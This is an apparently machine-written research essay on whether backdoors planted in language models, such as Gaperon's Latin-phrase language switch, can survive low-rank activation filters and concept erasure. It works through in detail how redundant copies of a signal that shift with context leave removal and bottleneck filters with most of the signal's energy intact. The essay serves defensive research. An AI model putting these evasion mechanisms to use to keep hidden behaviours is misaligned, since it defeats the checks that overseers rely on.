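# Can a hidden behavior in a language model survive low-rank activation filters by being encoded redundantly?

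## What are hidden behaviors, and what does a low-rank activation filter do to them?

A backdoor in a language model is a behavior, planted during training, that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a phrase or a writing style. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Outsiders have several chances to plant one, because developers train language models largely on text from the public web and many users adapt models that somebody else trained.

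Low-rank activation filters try to break the link between the trigger and the planted behavior, while some other defenses search for the trigger itself. The filters either delete a few dimensions from a model's activations, which are the vectors it computes as it reads, or force those vectors through a narrow layer.

### A harmless example

Godey, Antoun and colleagues trained Gaperon, a family of English-French models, and put two backdoors in it for safety research (*Gaperon*, 2025). One three-word Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch from English to German. The French trigger is "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, *LLM Forensics*, 2026).

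The developers planted this behavior using only training text. A language model learns by predicting what comes next, so each poisoned sample begins in natural English, runs into the Latin phrase and continues in French. For the French trigger, the developers scattered 25,600 of these samples through the training data, and the model saw each one once. Fewer would probably have been enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish. They found that 250 documents were enough for every model size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

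The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behavior appears. Gaperon's developers tested the triggers on 1,000 web documents newer than the training data and counted how often the model switched language. The 8-billion-parameter model switched to French 98.9% of the time. The trigger's three words can also work in a different order. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the five other orders still worked at least 96% of the time, and the full reversal worked about 70% of the time.

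An ASR means little on its own, since a model that always wrote French would score 100%. Souly and colleagues therefore also report how often the model keeps to its language when there is no trigger, and how often it ignores a phrase that resembles the trigger. Not all studies define ASR the same way. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (Lamparth and Reuel, 2023) studies a backdoor that produces toxic text, and its ASR is the average probability of toxicity that a classifier assigns to the outputs, so an ASR of 40% does not mean that 40% of the outputs were toxic.

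### The residual stream, and what it means to be "represented" in it

Gaperon is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token position from layer to layer. In the 8-billion-parameter model that vector has 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. Every layer reads the vector through a linear map and adds its own result back in, once from attention, which moves information between positions, and once from a small network called the MLP, which works on one position at a time:

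h(new) = h(old) + W_attn z_attn + W_mlp z_mlp

Here each z is what the module has computed, and each W is the matrix that writes it into the stream. Each layer adds to the vector without overwriting it, so whatever one layer adds stays until another layer adds its negative.

A direction is a unit vector u in this space, and the inner product u·x measures how much of an activation x lies along it. Several directions span a subspace. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) states the strong hypothesis that the space splits into a subspace that holds all the information about a concept and an orthogonal remainder that holds none. A natural way to study a backdoor is through the trigger difference, which is the activation on an input with the trigger minus the activation on the same input without it. In the simplest case, every trigger difference is a multiple of one direction.

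*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates three senses, of at least three in use, in which a direction "represents" a concept. The differences between matched pairs of inputs may all lie in one shared subspace. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) may be able to detect the concept. Adding a vector to the activations may also change the concept. One of these can hold without another, and Gaperon's French trigger shows this happening both ways.

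Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to tell French from English at each layer. Through much of the middle of the network, the probes classified triggered text as English, although corrupting the activation at the trigger's last token, at any of those layers, stopped the switch to French. The model was therefore using a signal that the probes did not detect. Antoun and colleagues found the opposite with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a trained dictionary that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features, each with its own direction and non-negative strength. One feature in an attention module identified triggered prompts perfectly, but deleting the selected features there did not reduce the switching at all. In the strongest French run, however, deleting features in the residual stream cut the rate of French from 82% to 3%. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language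 Modeling Loss* (2026) makes the general point that a model does not necessarily rely on a readable concept, and that deleting the concept's direction and watching the behavior is a way to test whether it does.

Lee and colleagues also caution in their survey that a claim about a direction is well defined only for a given model, layer, feature and dataset. The claim that the backdoor is one direction therefore applies only to one layer and one set of prompts. They also caution that some features are not single directions. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions.

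### Two filters that share a name

A removal filter of rank k begins with k chosen directions at right angles to one another, stacked as the columns of a matrix U. It computes

x′ = (I − UUᵀ)x

Uᵀx gives the k coordinates of x along the chosen directions, multiplying by U turns those coordinates back into a vector, and the filter subtracts that vector from x. With k = 1 in Gaperon's stream, the filter leaves the other 4,095 dimensions unchanged.

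One way to choose U is to average the trigger difference over many inputs. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) does this with images. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) does much the same for language models, and also subtracts the part that lies along the mean ordinary activation. Both methods require the trigger, which Karayalçin and colleagues call unrealistic for a working defense. Kim and colleagues assume that some other tool has already found it. An average is always a single vector, so getting one direction from either method is no evidence that the signal has only one.

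A bottleneck filter of width r computes x′ = BAx, where A reduces the activation vector x to r numbers and B expands them back to full length, so at most r dimensions get through. Hernandez (2024), in *If You Don't Understand It, Don't Use It*, put such a filter at one location in GPT-2 small, so that the activation at every position had to pass through it. The widths ranged from 100 to 700, out of 768 dimensions. Hernandez then froze the model and trained only the filter on clean text, which doesn't require knowing the trigger. This removed the backdoors at some settings but not at others.

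In a removal filter, "low rank" describes the part that is discarded, while in a bottleneck filter it describes the part that is kept. Hernandez calls the bottleneck a LoRA layer, which is confusing because a LoRA adapter is usually a small trainable addition to a weight matrix. It turns Wx into Wx + BAx, where BA has rank r. The original Wx term remains, so the adapter doesn't create a bottleneck. Lamparth and Reuel use a different method, replacing a whole attention or MLP module with a rank-r matrix built from the main directions of that module's activations. This limits what the module can write to the residual stream, but anything already in the stream bypasses the module.

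Either filter can fail to delete a backdoor's signal. A removal filter fails when part of the trigger difference lies outside the k deleted directions, because it leaves that part unchanged. The defender may have chosen the wrong directions, or the signal may span more than k directions, in which case no choice of U can cover it.

A bottleneck filter discards far more, at least d − r dimensions of a d-dimensional stream, but it fails when the signal lies along a direction it keeps. A one-dimensional signal needs only one of the r dimensions that remain. Training on clean text pushes the filter to keep the directions ordinary text uses, and a backdoor may use the same ones. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, found that many of the attention heads that respond most to Gaperon's triggers also handle output language in ordinary text. For the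 most strongly shared head, the average output under the trigger had a cosine similarity of 0.13 to 0.80 with its output on natural text in the same language, depending on the model and language. At the upper end of that range, a filter that preserved the model's French would probably preserve a good part of the trigger's signal too.

A removal filter at a single layer has another weakness, which is that later layers can write the deleted direction again. Weight orthogonalization deals with this by editing the model. For a direction u, every matrix W that writes into the stream becomes

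W′ = W − uuᵀW

Then uᵀW′ = 0, so the module's output never has a component along u. Karayalçin and colleagues apply the edit to the embedding layer and to all the attention and MLP output matrices, following earlier work by Arditi and colleagues on how language models refuse requests. Kim and colleagues edit only layers 12 to 34 and estimate a new direction for each. This stops each of those layers from writing along its own direction but does not remove what earlier layers have written. The edit deletes no more directions than the filter would, so if the signal also runs along another direction v, the layers can still write along v.

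### What "spread out" can mean

A behavior can be spread over many neurons and still be a single direction. For example, a vector with 1/64 in each of its 4,096 places uses every coordinate of the residual stream, but a rank-1 removal filter deletes it completely. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the residual stream has no privileged axes, so one could rotate the whole space and adjust the matrices to match without changing the model's behavior. Individual neurons matter more inside the MLPs, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) finds that they are as sparse a set of features as an SAE provides. But counting the neurons involved in a behavior does not show how many directions a filter would have to delete.

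Whether a low-rank filter can remove a behavior depends on how many directions encode it at a single layer. Suppose the trigger differences from many prompts form the columns of a matrix. If they are all multiples of one vector, the matrix has rank 1. If they point in different directions on different prompts, the matrix has a higher rank and the encoding is dispersed. Karayalçin and colleagues saw a sign of this in image models whose trigger changes from picture to picture. Adding one fixed vector to the early-layer activations of clean images did not reproduce the backdoor's full success rate.

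A behavior can also be spread over layers, modules or token positions. Kulumba and colleagues found that about ten attention heads across four early layers assemble the signal for Gaperon's French trigger, with none responsible for more than about 3% of the effect. But the whole signal then passes through the trigger's last token, where it can be blocked, with "no redundant parallel pathway through other positions". The experiment replaced the entire 4,096-number vector at that position, so it doesn't show how many directions the signal occupies there.

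Being spread out is also different from being redundant. An encoding is redundant if the signal sits in several directions and any one of them is enough to produce the behavior, just as any one of three copies of a key is enough to open a door. If the behavior needs all of the directions, as a door with three different locks needs all three keys, then removing one direction is enough to prevent it.

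Redundant copies can be easy to remove if they always appear in the same proportions. Say the trigger adds signal along each of three orthogonal directions, and the model switches to French if any one amount is above 0.5. If the amounts are always 1, 1 and 1, every trigger difference is the same vector, and a rank-1 filter that removes that direction deletes all three copies. If the amounts vary from prompt to prompt and only average 1, 1 and 1, the same filter can fail. On a prompt where they are 2, 0.5 and 0.5, it leaves 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the first copy still switches the language. A redundant encoding is hard for a removal filter to delete when its copies vary separately, because it is then dispersed as well. A bottleneck filter fails if the dimensions it keeps include even one sufficient copy.

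The question is whether a backdoor can keep a high ASR under a low-rank filter because some sufficient copy of its signal always gets through, and whether the backdoors that training actually produces have that structure. The filter acts at one layer and either deletes k directions or keeps only r, where k or r is small compared with the width of the stream. We assume that the model still handles ordinary text acceptably with the filter in place.

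## When does deleting a few directions remove a signal, and when can it not?

Suppose a defender knows the trigger and has recorded activations at one layer from prompts with and without it. The defender wants to edit the activations so that the two groups look alike. Researchers call this concept erasure. They mostly use it to remove attributes such as gender or race from a model's activations, but the mathematics is the same for any yes/no label, including "trigger present".

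### Why one direction can be enough

A linear classifier predicts the label of an activation x from a score, w·x + b. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) defines a criterion called linear guardedness, which activations meet if, for every convex loss, no such score achieves a lower average loss than a constant guess. Convex losses include the logistic loss used to train most probes. The paper proves that activations meet this criterion exactly when every class has the same mean activation.

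The proof uses the fact that a convex loss averaged over a group is at least as large as the loss at the group's average score. If both groups have the same mean activation, any linear score has the same average in both, so using that average as a constant score gives a loss that is no higher. If the means differ, a score that rises slightly in the direction of the difference has a lower loss than the constant.

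A yes/no label has only two means, μ₁ with the trigger and μ₀ without it. Let δ = μ₁ − μ₀. Any linear edit that sends δ to zero makes the means equal, so deleting one direction is enough, however wide the stream is. The simplest such edit is the rank-1 removal filter along δ:

x′ = x − δ (δᵀx) / (δᵀδ)

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, call this Mean Projection. LEACE uses a different formula:

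r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all the activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) "whitens" the activations, which means rescaling them so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated. P is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of Σ^(−1/2)Σ_xz, where Σ_xz is the covariance between the activation and the label. So the formula centers x, whitens it, picks out the part that varies with the label, undoes the whitening and subtracts the result. For a yes/no label, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, P has rank one at most. The formula then reduces to

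r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Both edits subtract a multiple of δ and differ only in how much they subtract. For example, an activation might have two coordinates, (n + t, n), where n depends on the ordinary text and t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not. Then δ = (1, 0). Mean Projection sets the first coordinate to zero, leaving (0, n). LEACE gets t from the difference between the two coordinates and subtracts t − p from the first, where p is the average of t. This leaves (n + p, n), which removes the trigger but keeps n in both coordinates. In general, LEACE makes the smallest change, in mean squared distance, of any affine edit that achieves linear guardedness. But the defender has to estimate Σ, which has over 8 million distinct entries for a stream of 4,096 dimensions.

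*Null It Out* (2020) introduced an older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to predict the label, deletes that classifier's direction from every activation, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats. Each new direction is orthogonal to the earlier ones, so for a yes/no label, n rounds are equivalent to one removal filter of rank n. One round is often not enough, because several directions can each carry part of the relation between activation and label.

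Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that on word vectors labeled by gender, INLP needed 10 to 15 projections to defeat linear classifiers, while Mean Projection needed one. They attribute the difference to INLP's use of a support vector machine, whose direction depends mostly on the points nearest the boundary between the groups, whereas Mean Projection uses every point. They also found that Mean Projection followed by random projections had much the same effect on the space as INLP, which suggests that many of INLP's later deletions do not target gender. For a label with many values, Belrose and colleagues report that LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, compared with 360 for INLP. If INLP deletes 15 directions when run on a backdoor, deleting fewer might therefore have been enough to remove the signal.

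### Eight directions, two signals

A backdoor acts on individual inputs, but equal means only constrain averages. An example with eight orthonormal directions, e₁ to e₈, shows that this difference can matter a lot. Suppose ordinary text has no component along any of them. We define the energy of a trigger difference as its squared length.

**In case A, the signal is fixed.** The trigger adds the same amount to all eight directions on every input, so the trigger difference is always the single vector e₁ + e₂ + … + e₈, with energy 8. A rank-1 filter along that vector removes the whole signal, even if each of the eight components would have been enough to produce the behavior. A defender who found and deleted only e₁ would leave 7/8 of the energy.

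**In Case B, the signal shifts with context.** In each of eight equally common contexts, the trigger adds one unit along a different one of the eight directions, such as e₁ in text about sport and e₂ in text about cooking. The mean difference is then (e₁ + … + e₈)/8. Deleting that direction from a trigger difference of e₁ leaves 7/8 along e₁ and −1/8 along each of the other seven. The remaining energy is 49/64 + 7/64 = 7/8, and by symmetry it is the same in every context.

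Choosing better directions does not help much. If the filter deletes k orthonormal directions, the columns of U, it removes an average energy of (1/8)Σⱼ‖Uᵀeⱼ‖² over the contexts. The sum cannot exceed k, so on average at least 1 − k/8 remains for any choice of directions.

| Filter | Energy left, fixed signal | Average energy left, shifting signal |
|---|---|---|
| Delete e₁ only | 7/8 | 7/8 (none in one context, all in the others) |
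| Delete the mean difference | 0 | 7/8 |
| Best filter of rank 4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Delete all eight | 0 | 0 |

INLP and LEACE do no better than Mean Projection on the shifting signal. The eight directions are interchangeable, so LEACE also deletes the mean difference, and INLP's first round does the same if its classifier weights the eight equally. The means are then equal, so no linear classifier trained with a convex loss can improve on a constant prediction, and INLP stops with 7/8 of the signal's energy remaining.

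The fixed signal shows that copying alone does not defeat a well-estimated filter, but any error in the estimated direction leaves some of the signal in place. If the estimated direction has cosine c with the true one, the filter leaves a share 1 − c² of a fixed signal's energy, which is about 10% at a cosine of 0.95. Deleting only e₁, which has a cosine of 1/√8 (about 0.35) with the full signal, leaves 7/8 of the energy.

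Silencing individual neurons can also fail to remove a signal. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, studied toxic text, not backdoors. Each MLP neuron writes its own vector into the residual stream, and they switched off the 500 neurons whose vectors looked most toxic. The toxicity score fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model. They attribute this to the remaining neurons, which can combine to write the same toxic directions. They got better results by removing a subspace. They ran a singular value decomposition on the activation differences between toxic and non-toxic sentences, pooled the main directions across layers, and projected the resulting subspace out of every MLP's weights. Weight orthogonalization does the same for a single direction.

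### Copies that vary

The hard case for a removal filter lies between these two. It is a redundant encoding whose copies vary separately. Suppose that, for each input, the trigger adds an independent random amount along each of the eight directions, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The mean difference still points along e₁ + … + e₈. Deleting that direction subtracts the input's average amount from every copy, leaving only each copy's deviation from that average. This removes 82.5% of the energy and makes the class means equal.

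Whether the behavior survives depends on how later layers read the signal. If they add up the eight amounts, the filter always stops the backdoor, because deviations from an average add up to zero. If any one copy above 0.5 is enough, the backdoor still works on about 80% of triggered inputs, because the largest of the eight deviations usually exceeds 0.5. This happens even though the filter has removed most of the energy and passed the test of linear guardedness.

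A filter can also remove most of the energy and still leave a signal that is easy to read. In Case B, a rank-7 filter could delete everything in the eight-dimensional subspace except the mean difference. Only 1/8 of the energy would remain, but it would be the same vector on every triggered input, so a linear classifier could detect it perfectly. The rank-1 filter along the mean leaves seven times as much energy, but what remains is harder to read.

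### Counting directions with effective rank

A defender who does not know the structure of the signal can measure it. Collect the trigger differences from many prompts as the columns of a matrix and compute its singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, whose squares give the energy along each of the matrix's main directions. The best removal filter of rank k, judged by energy, deletes the first k of those directions and leaves the share that belongs to the rest. A common summary is the effective rank:

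effective rank = (Σ s²)² / Σ s⁴

If m singular values are equal and the others are zero, the formula gives an effective rank of exactly m. So the fixed signal has an effective rank of 1 and the shifting signal 8. The eight varying copies have an effective rank of about 1.5, but the rank-1 filter left that backdoor working most of the time, so an effective rank near 1 doesn't guarantee that a rank-1 filter will disable a backdoor.

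When the effective rank is low, a few directions hold most of the energy, but the rest can still matter. For example, if one direction holds 90% of the energy and 100 others share the remaining 10% equally, the effective rank is only 1.23. Deleting the main direction leaves 10% of the energy, and deleting ten more still leaves 9%. If 10% is enough to trigger the behavior, a defender needs a filter of far higher rank than 1.23 suggests. The full list of singular values is more informative than the effective rank, and the ASR with the filter in place is more informative than either.

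The measurement can also go wrong. Subtracting the average difference before computing the singular values removes the shared part of the signal, which in Case A leaves a matrix of zeros. Too few prompts give too low a count, because n differences have rank at most n. Noise raises the count, because a trigger phrase also changes activations in ways unrelated to the planted behavior. Measuring again with a harmless phrase of the same length gives a rough estimate of how large these unrelated changes are.

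The number of directions is less of an obstacle for a bottleneck filter, x′ = BAx. In the narrowest one Hernandez tried, A sends at least 668 dimensions to zero, so it could remove all eight signal directions. But nothing in the training steers A toward those eight. When ordinary text has no component along e₁, training on it gives no gradient that would change how A treats e₁. Part of the signal may then pass through as an arbitrary mixture of the output directions, which later layers may or may not respond to.

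### Why a nonlinear layer can still read the signal

After filtering along the mean difference in Case B, no linear score can predict the trigger, as measured by convex loss, but a small MLP still can. It can use eight ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, with unit j computing ReLU(x·eⱼ − 1/2). On a filtered input with the trigger, the unit for that context outputs 7/8 − 1/2 = 3/8 and the others output zero. Without the trigger, all eight output zero, so the sum of the outputs is 3/8 with the trigger and 0 without it in every context.

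Applying a hard threshold to a single linear score can reveal a lot about whether the trigger is present. In seven of the eight contexts, a filtered activation has −1/8 along e₁ with the trigger and 0 without it. A rule that flags anything below −1/16 catches 7/8 of the triggered inputs and raises no false alarms. This is consistent with the LEACE theorem because a convex loss also counts how far each score is from where it should be. The remaining context, at +7/8, is so far on the wrong side that it cancels the gains from the other seven. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the general point that a linear score can still be informative when the means are equal, as measured by AUROC, which is how often a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. In a real model, ordinary variation along e₁ could easily hide an offset of 1/8, though an offset of 7/8 is harder to hide.

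The output layer of a language model is nonlinear in a similar way. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) proved in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* that, under some assumptions, a downstream linear classifier with two outputs cannot recover a label that linear erasure has removed. A classifier with more outputs can. For example, suppose activations form four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane, and the label is "yes" in two opposite quadrants and "no" in the other two. The two groups have the same mean, but a softmax classifier with four outputs can still identify the quadrant, and therefore the label. A language model ends in a softmax over thousands of tokens, so even a filter placed just before the output layer does not guarantee that the model's choice of token is independent of the trigger.

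Experiments on real word vectors show the same gap. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that a nonlinear classifier could still identify gender with 81.6% accuracy after they used Mean Projection to remove it, and with 85.0% accuracy after they used INLP, which deletes many more directions.

Some edits can give a nonlinear reader more information about the signal they are meant to remove. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, warns that this can happen with a version of LEACE it has published that also takes each input's true label. Suppose a coordinate is +1 on 75% of triggered inputs and −1 on the rest, with the proportions reversed for clean inputs. The best guess from this coordinate about whether an input is triggered is right 75% of the time. Subtracting each group's own mean gives 0.5 or −1.5 with the trigger, and 1.5 or −0.5 without it. The means are now equal, but every value identifies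 its group. A defense that first detects a trigger and then applies a special correction to those inputs runs this risk if the correction only equalizes the means.

### Erasing more than the averages

A complete erasure would make the edited activation Z statistically independent of the label A, so that no classifier of any kind could do better than chance. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives how much of the original activation X can survive this:

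I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The left side is the information Z keeps about X, and the right side is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. H(X | A) is smaller than H(X) by at most the entropy of the label, which is at most one bit for a yes/no label. So the bound leaves room for erasing "trigger present" while losing almost no information about X. The result assumes that the set of possible activations is finite and that the groups don't overlap. Some distributions don't allow an eraser that reaches the bound.

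Practical methods have deleted many more directions. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) presents a method that learns a projection to make the whole distributions of the two groups match, not only their means. The paper describes nonlinear erasure as still largely an open problem. On the shifting signal, such a projection would have to delete all eight directions, because ordinary text is zero throughout their span and the signal would differ from zero in any part that was left.

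Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, trained nonlinear classifiers to recover gender or race from activations that earlier methods had edited. In their main comparisons, the best earlier method left these classifiers 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Their own method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks to reduce a kernel-based measure of dependence, which is zero only when the activation and the label are independent. It brought the classifiers down to about chance but also removed other information. How much it removed varied with the model and with whether the method was given the task to preserve.

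Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduced that loss of other information. They train an encoder to produce a version of the activation that is independent of the label, and a decoder to rebuild the original from that version plus the label. They prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the independence is exact, the encoder has removed the label and kept everything else. Training may not reach this ideal, and the proof assumes that the rest of the information is independent of the label to begin with. On short biographies run through the language model BERT, with gender prediction down to 56% (about chance), their method kept 74% accuracy at predicting the person's profession, compared with 56% to 61% for Obliviator.

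Most of this evidence comes from stored activations and classifiers trained on them, while a backdoor filter has to work inside a running model. Simai and colleagues ran one test in a running model, on toxicity. Repeatedly replacing the model's whole activation with the decoder's output can let small errors build up during generation, so they added only the change the decoder predicted. At the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, their method lowered the average toxicity of the text from 0.163 to 0.074. An affine edit that matches only means and covariances lowered it to 0.078 with about the same loss of relevance to the prompt, so the nonlinear method had little advantage at that setting. All these methods also need labeled examples, so a defender would have to know the trigger already, and the examples would have to cover the contexts in which the signal shifts.

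### Later layers can detect the trigger again

Even a filter that removes the signal perfectly removes it only at its own layer. If the filter acts at every token position, all later layers compute from the filtered stream. If it skips some positions, attention can copy the signal from those. Even with every position filtered, later layers can still write along a deleted direction unless the defender has also edited their weights. The filter deletes the signal that the trigger is present, but the information the model used to detect the trigger may remain. Gaperon's trigger is three Latin words, and information about which words appeared at which positions can occupy many other dimensions. A later layer that can recognize the words can write the signal again.

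Whether any later layer does this depends on what the model learned in training. According to Kulumba and colleagues, the attention heads that assemble Gaperon's French signal sit in four early layers. If a filter came before those layers, the heads could still assemble the signal, as long as the trigger words themselves got through. A filter after those layers would stop the behavior unless later heads can also assemble the signal, and Kulumba and colleagues' experiments at the trigger's last token suggest that they cannot. Very late in the network, a filter may have nothing useful to delete, because the model has already turned the signal into a preference for French words.

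Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, measured how completely a network can rebuild a deleted part of its activation, though not in a backdoored model. Zhu merged two fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B and deleted the part of the merged model's activation that goes beyond what the two fine-tunings contribute separately. When Zhu deleted this part after an early layer (3 or 8), it returned to 99% or 100% of its original size by the end of the 28-layer network and pointed in nearly the same direction as before. It recovered to 94% after a deletion at layer 14 and to 84% after one at layer 20. Only the late deletions had a lasting effect on the output.

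A backdoor's signal may not recover as fully. In Zhu's merged models, the fine-tunings keep acting in the layers after the deletion, so those layers can produce the missing part again themselves. Later layers can't do this for a backdoor whose detector sits only in a few early layers. A backdoor with detectors at several depths would be closer to Zhu's case, and measuring the effective rank at any one layer would not reveal that redundancy.

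One response is to filter at every layer. Belrose and colleagues do this with LEACE, fitting the edits in order from the first layer to the last, because each edit changes the activations that later layers produce. If a layer rebuilds a fixed signal, the next filter removes it, if that filter has the right direction. The shifting signal of Case B can survive every filter, because each one deletes the mean difference and leaves most of the signal's energy on every input.

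## How much room does a residual stream have for extra copies of a signal?

A removal filter fails when the copies of a signal vary separately along more directions than the filter deletes. A stream of 4,096 dimensions has 4,096 orthogonal directions, and a rank-10 filter deletes only 10. But the features of ordinary text already occupy that space, so extra copies have to share it. In this kind of sharing, called superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are nearly but not exactly orthogonal.

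### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, popularized the idea by training very small networks in which they could watch it happen. Each network receives a list x of n features, squeezes it into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and tries to rebuild the list:

h = Wx, x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction that stores feature i. Training minimizes the squared error of x̂, with more weight on the more important features. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

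"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a small network that has two dimensions to represent five features. When all the features are always active, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. When each feature is inactive 80% of the time, it stores four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

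The pentagon works only because the features are sparse. Neighboring directions have a cosine of 0.31, and the others have a cosine of −0.81. If one feature is active with strength 1, reading the other four gives 0.31 or −0.81 when the right answer is zero. The ReLU removes the negative values, and a negative bias can remove the small positive ones. But if both neighbors of an inactive feature are active, its reading is 0.62, which looks like a real signal. If each feature is active with probability p, the benefit of storing one more grows with p, while the damage from these errors grows with p² because they require two features to be active together. Storing extra features therefore becomes more worthwhile as they become rarer.

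A backdoor trigger is very rare in ordinary text, which suggests that its signal takes little room to store. This reasoning doesn't carry over directly to copies of the signal, because the toy model's basic setup assumes that features switch on independently, while copies tend to switch on together. When Elhage and colleagues tried features that often occur together, the networks tended to give them orthogonal directions, but could merge them into one when room ran short. Merged copies would be easy to filter, since deleting one direction removes them all.

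### Counting nearly orthogonal directions

In a d-dimensional space, the squared components of a random unit vector along d orthogonal axes add up to 1. Each component's square averages 1/d, because the vector is equally likely to point in any direction. The typical overlap between two random directions, meaning the absolute value of their inner product, is therefore about 1/√d. Gaperon's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the typical overlap there is about 1/64, or 0.016.

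Much larger overlaps are very unlikely. The chance that two random directions overlap by ε or more is at most 2exp(−dε²/2). Among N random directions there are about N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that break the tolerance is less than N²exp(−dε²/2). When this is below 1, at least one choice of N directions has no bad pairs. So it is always possible to find at least

N ≈ exp(dε²/4)

directions whose overlaps all stay below ε. At a fixed tolerance, this number grows exponentially with the dimension, and doubling d squares it. With d = 4,096, a tolerance of 0.1 allows at least 28,000 directions, about seven times the number of dimensions. A tolerance of 0.2 allows about 6 × 10¹⁷.

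### Why more directions stop helping

Superposition lets the residual stream represent more than d features, but their directions still span at most d dimensions, and a removal filter acts on dimensions rather than individual features.

If the shifting signal had N orthogonal copies instead of eight, the best filter of rank k would leave an average of 1 − k/N of the energy. Against a filter of rank 10, 20 copies keep half of the energy, 100 keep 90% and 4,096 keep 99.76%, so the first hundred provide most of the protection. Adding more copies cannot raise the figure further, because the residual stream has only d = 4,096 dimensions. The matrix Σuⱼuⱼᵀ, summed over the copies' unit directions uⱼ, has a trace of N and at most d nonzero eigenvalues, so its k largest eigenvalues add up to at least kN/d. The best filter therefore always removes at least k/d of the average energy, and a signal with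 28,000 nearly orthogonal copies is no harder to filter than one with 4,096 orthogonal copies.

In a residual stream with d dimensions, a filter that deletes k random directions removes k/d of a given direction's energy on average. For k = 10 and d = 4,096, that is about 0.24%. The chance that such a filter removes even 1% is roughly one in 100,000, so a defender has almost no chance of removing a copy by guessing. Even if the defender finds ten copies and deletes them exactly, an eleventh loses only about 0.24% of its energy if it overlaps with them about as much as random directions typically do.

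Copying is less useful against a bottleneck filter that treats all directions alike. In GPT-2 small, a filter that kept a random 100 of the 768 dimensions would pass about 13% of the energy along any direction, give or take 2 percentage points. A later layer that read each copy along that copy's own direction would get about 0.13 from every copy of strength 1. If the layer responded only when a single copy gave it at least 0.5, adding copies would not help. But Hernandez's filters were trained, so they probably kept some directions much better than others. In that case, more copies would raise the chance that at least one lies along a direction the filter keeps.

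### What interference costs

If an activation is a sum of features, x = Σfⱼuⱼ, reading feature i along its own direction gives

uᵢ·x = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ(uᵢ·uⱼ), summed over j ≠ i

The second term is interference. With s other features active at strength 1 along random directions, its standard deviation is about √(s/d), or 0.16 for s = 100 and d = 4,096. Adding ten copies of a backdoor signal, all active at once, barely raises it. Adding a hundred raises it to 0.22, and adding a thousand raises it to 0.52, about half the strength of a single feature.

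This noise mostly affects triggered inputs, because the copies are inactive without the trigger. It still matters there because Gaperon has to write sensible French after switching language. On clean text, the main problem is false alarms. Suppose that any copy above 0.5 is enough to produce the behavior, and that the 100 ordinary features cause normally distributed noise. One copy would then exceed 0.5 by chance at about 0.07% of token positions. With 100 copies whose noise is independent, at least one would do so at 6.6% of positions, so the behavior would often appear without the trigger. Doubling both the signal and the threshold makes false alarms negligible, but it also doubles the noise that each copy adds to other features and makes the signal easier to find.

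Trained models tolerate some interference. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies connections that exist between features only because the features share dimensions. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from Anthropic, identifies such a connection in a trained one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional stream. After the token "IN", the direct path from input to output most strongly favors "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection can only make predictions worse, but other paths usually outweigh it. The researchers rewrote the model's 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Deleting the least effective 70% of these connections raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. A few extra copies of a backdoor signal might therefore do little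 visible harm, although this evidence comes from one tiny model without a backdoor.

### Using a copy takes more than storing it

A copy in the stream affects the output only if an earlier layer detects the trigger and writes the copy, and a later layer reads it.

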